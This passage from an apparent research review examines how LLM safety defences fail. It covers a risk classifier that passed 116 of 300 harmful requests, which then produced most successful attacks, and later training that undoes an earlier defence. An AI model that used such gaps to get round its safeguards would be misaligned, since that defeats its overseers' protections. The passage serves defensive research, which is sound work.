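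Their first design protected only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. Defences like JRS-Rem, which act only above a threshold, could have the same weakness.

Adding a second defence can also weaken the first. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with one defence and then another, using defences for safety, privacy and fairness. In 57 of 144 ordered combinations, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first. They trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. But in all 12 cases where a form of adversarial training followed a fairness defence, it reversed between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain.

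Meng and colleagues found that, in some of the conflicts, the first defence had worked partly by moving activations along a particular direction, and the second moved them back. Penalising such reversals during the second round of training reduced the damage in the six cases where they tried it. None of their defences was a projection, but a projection depends on its direction still representing the same thing. A company that adds a projection and later retrains the model for another purpose should estimate the direction again and repeat its attack tests.
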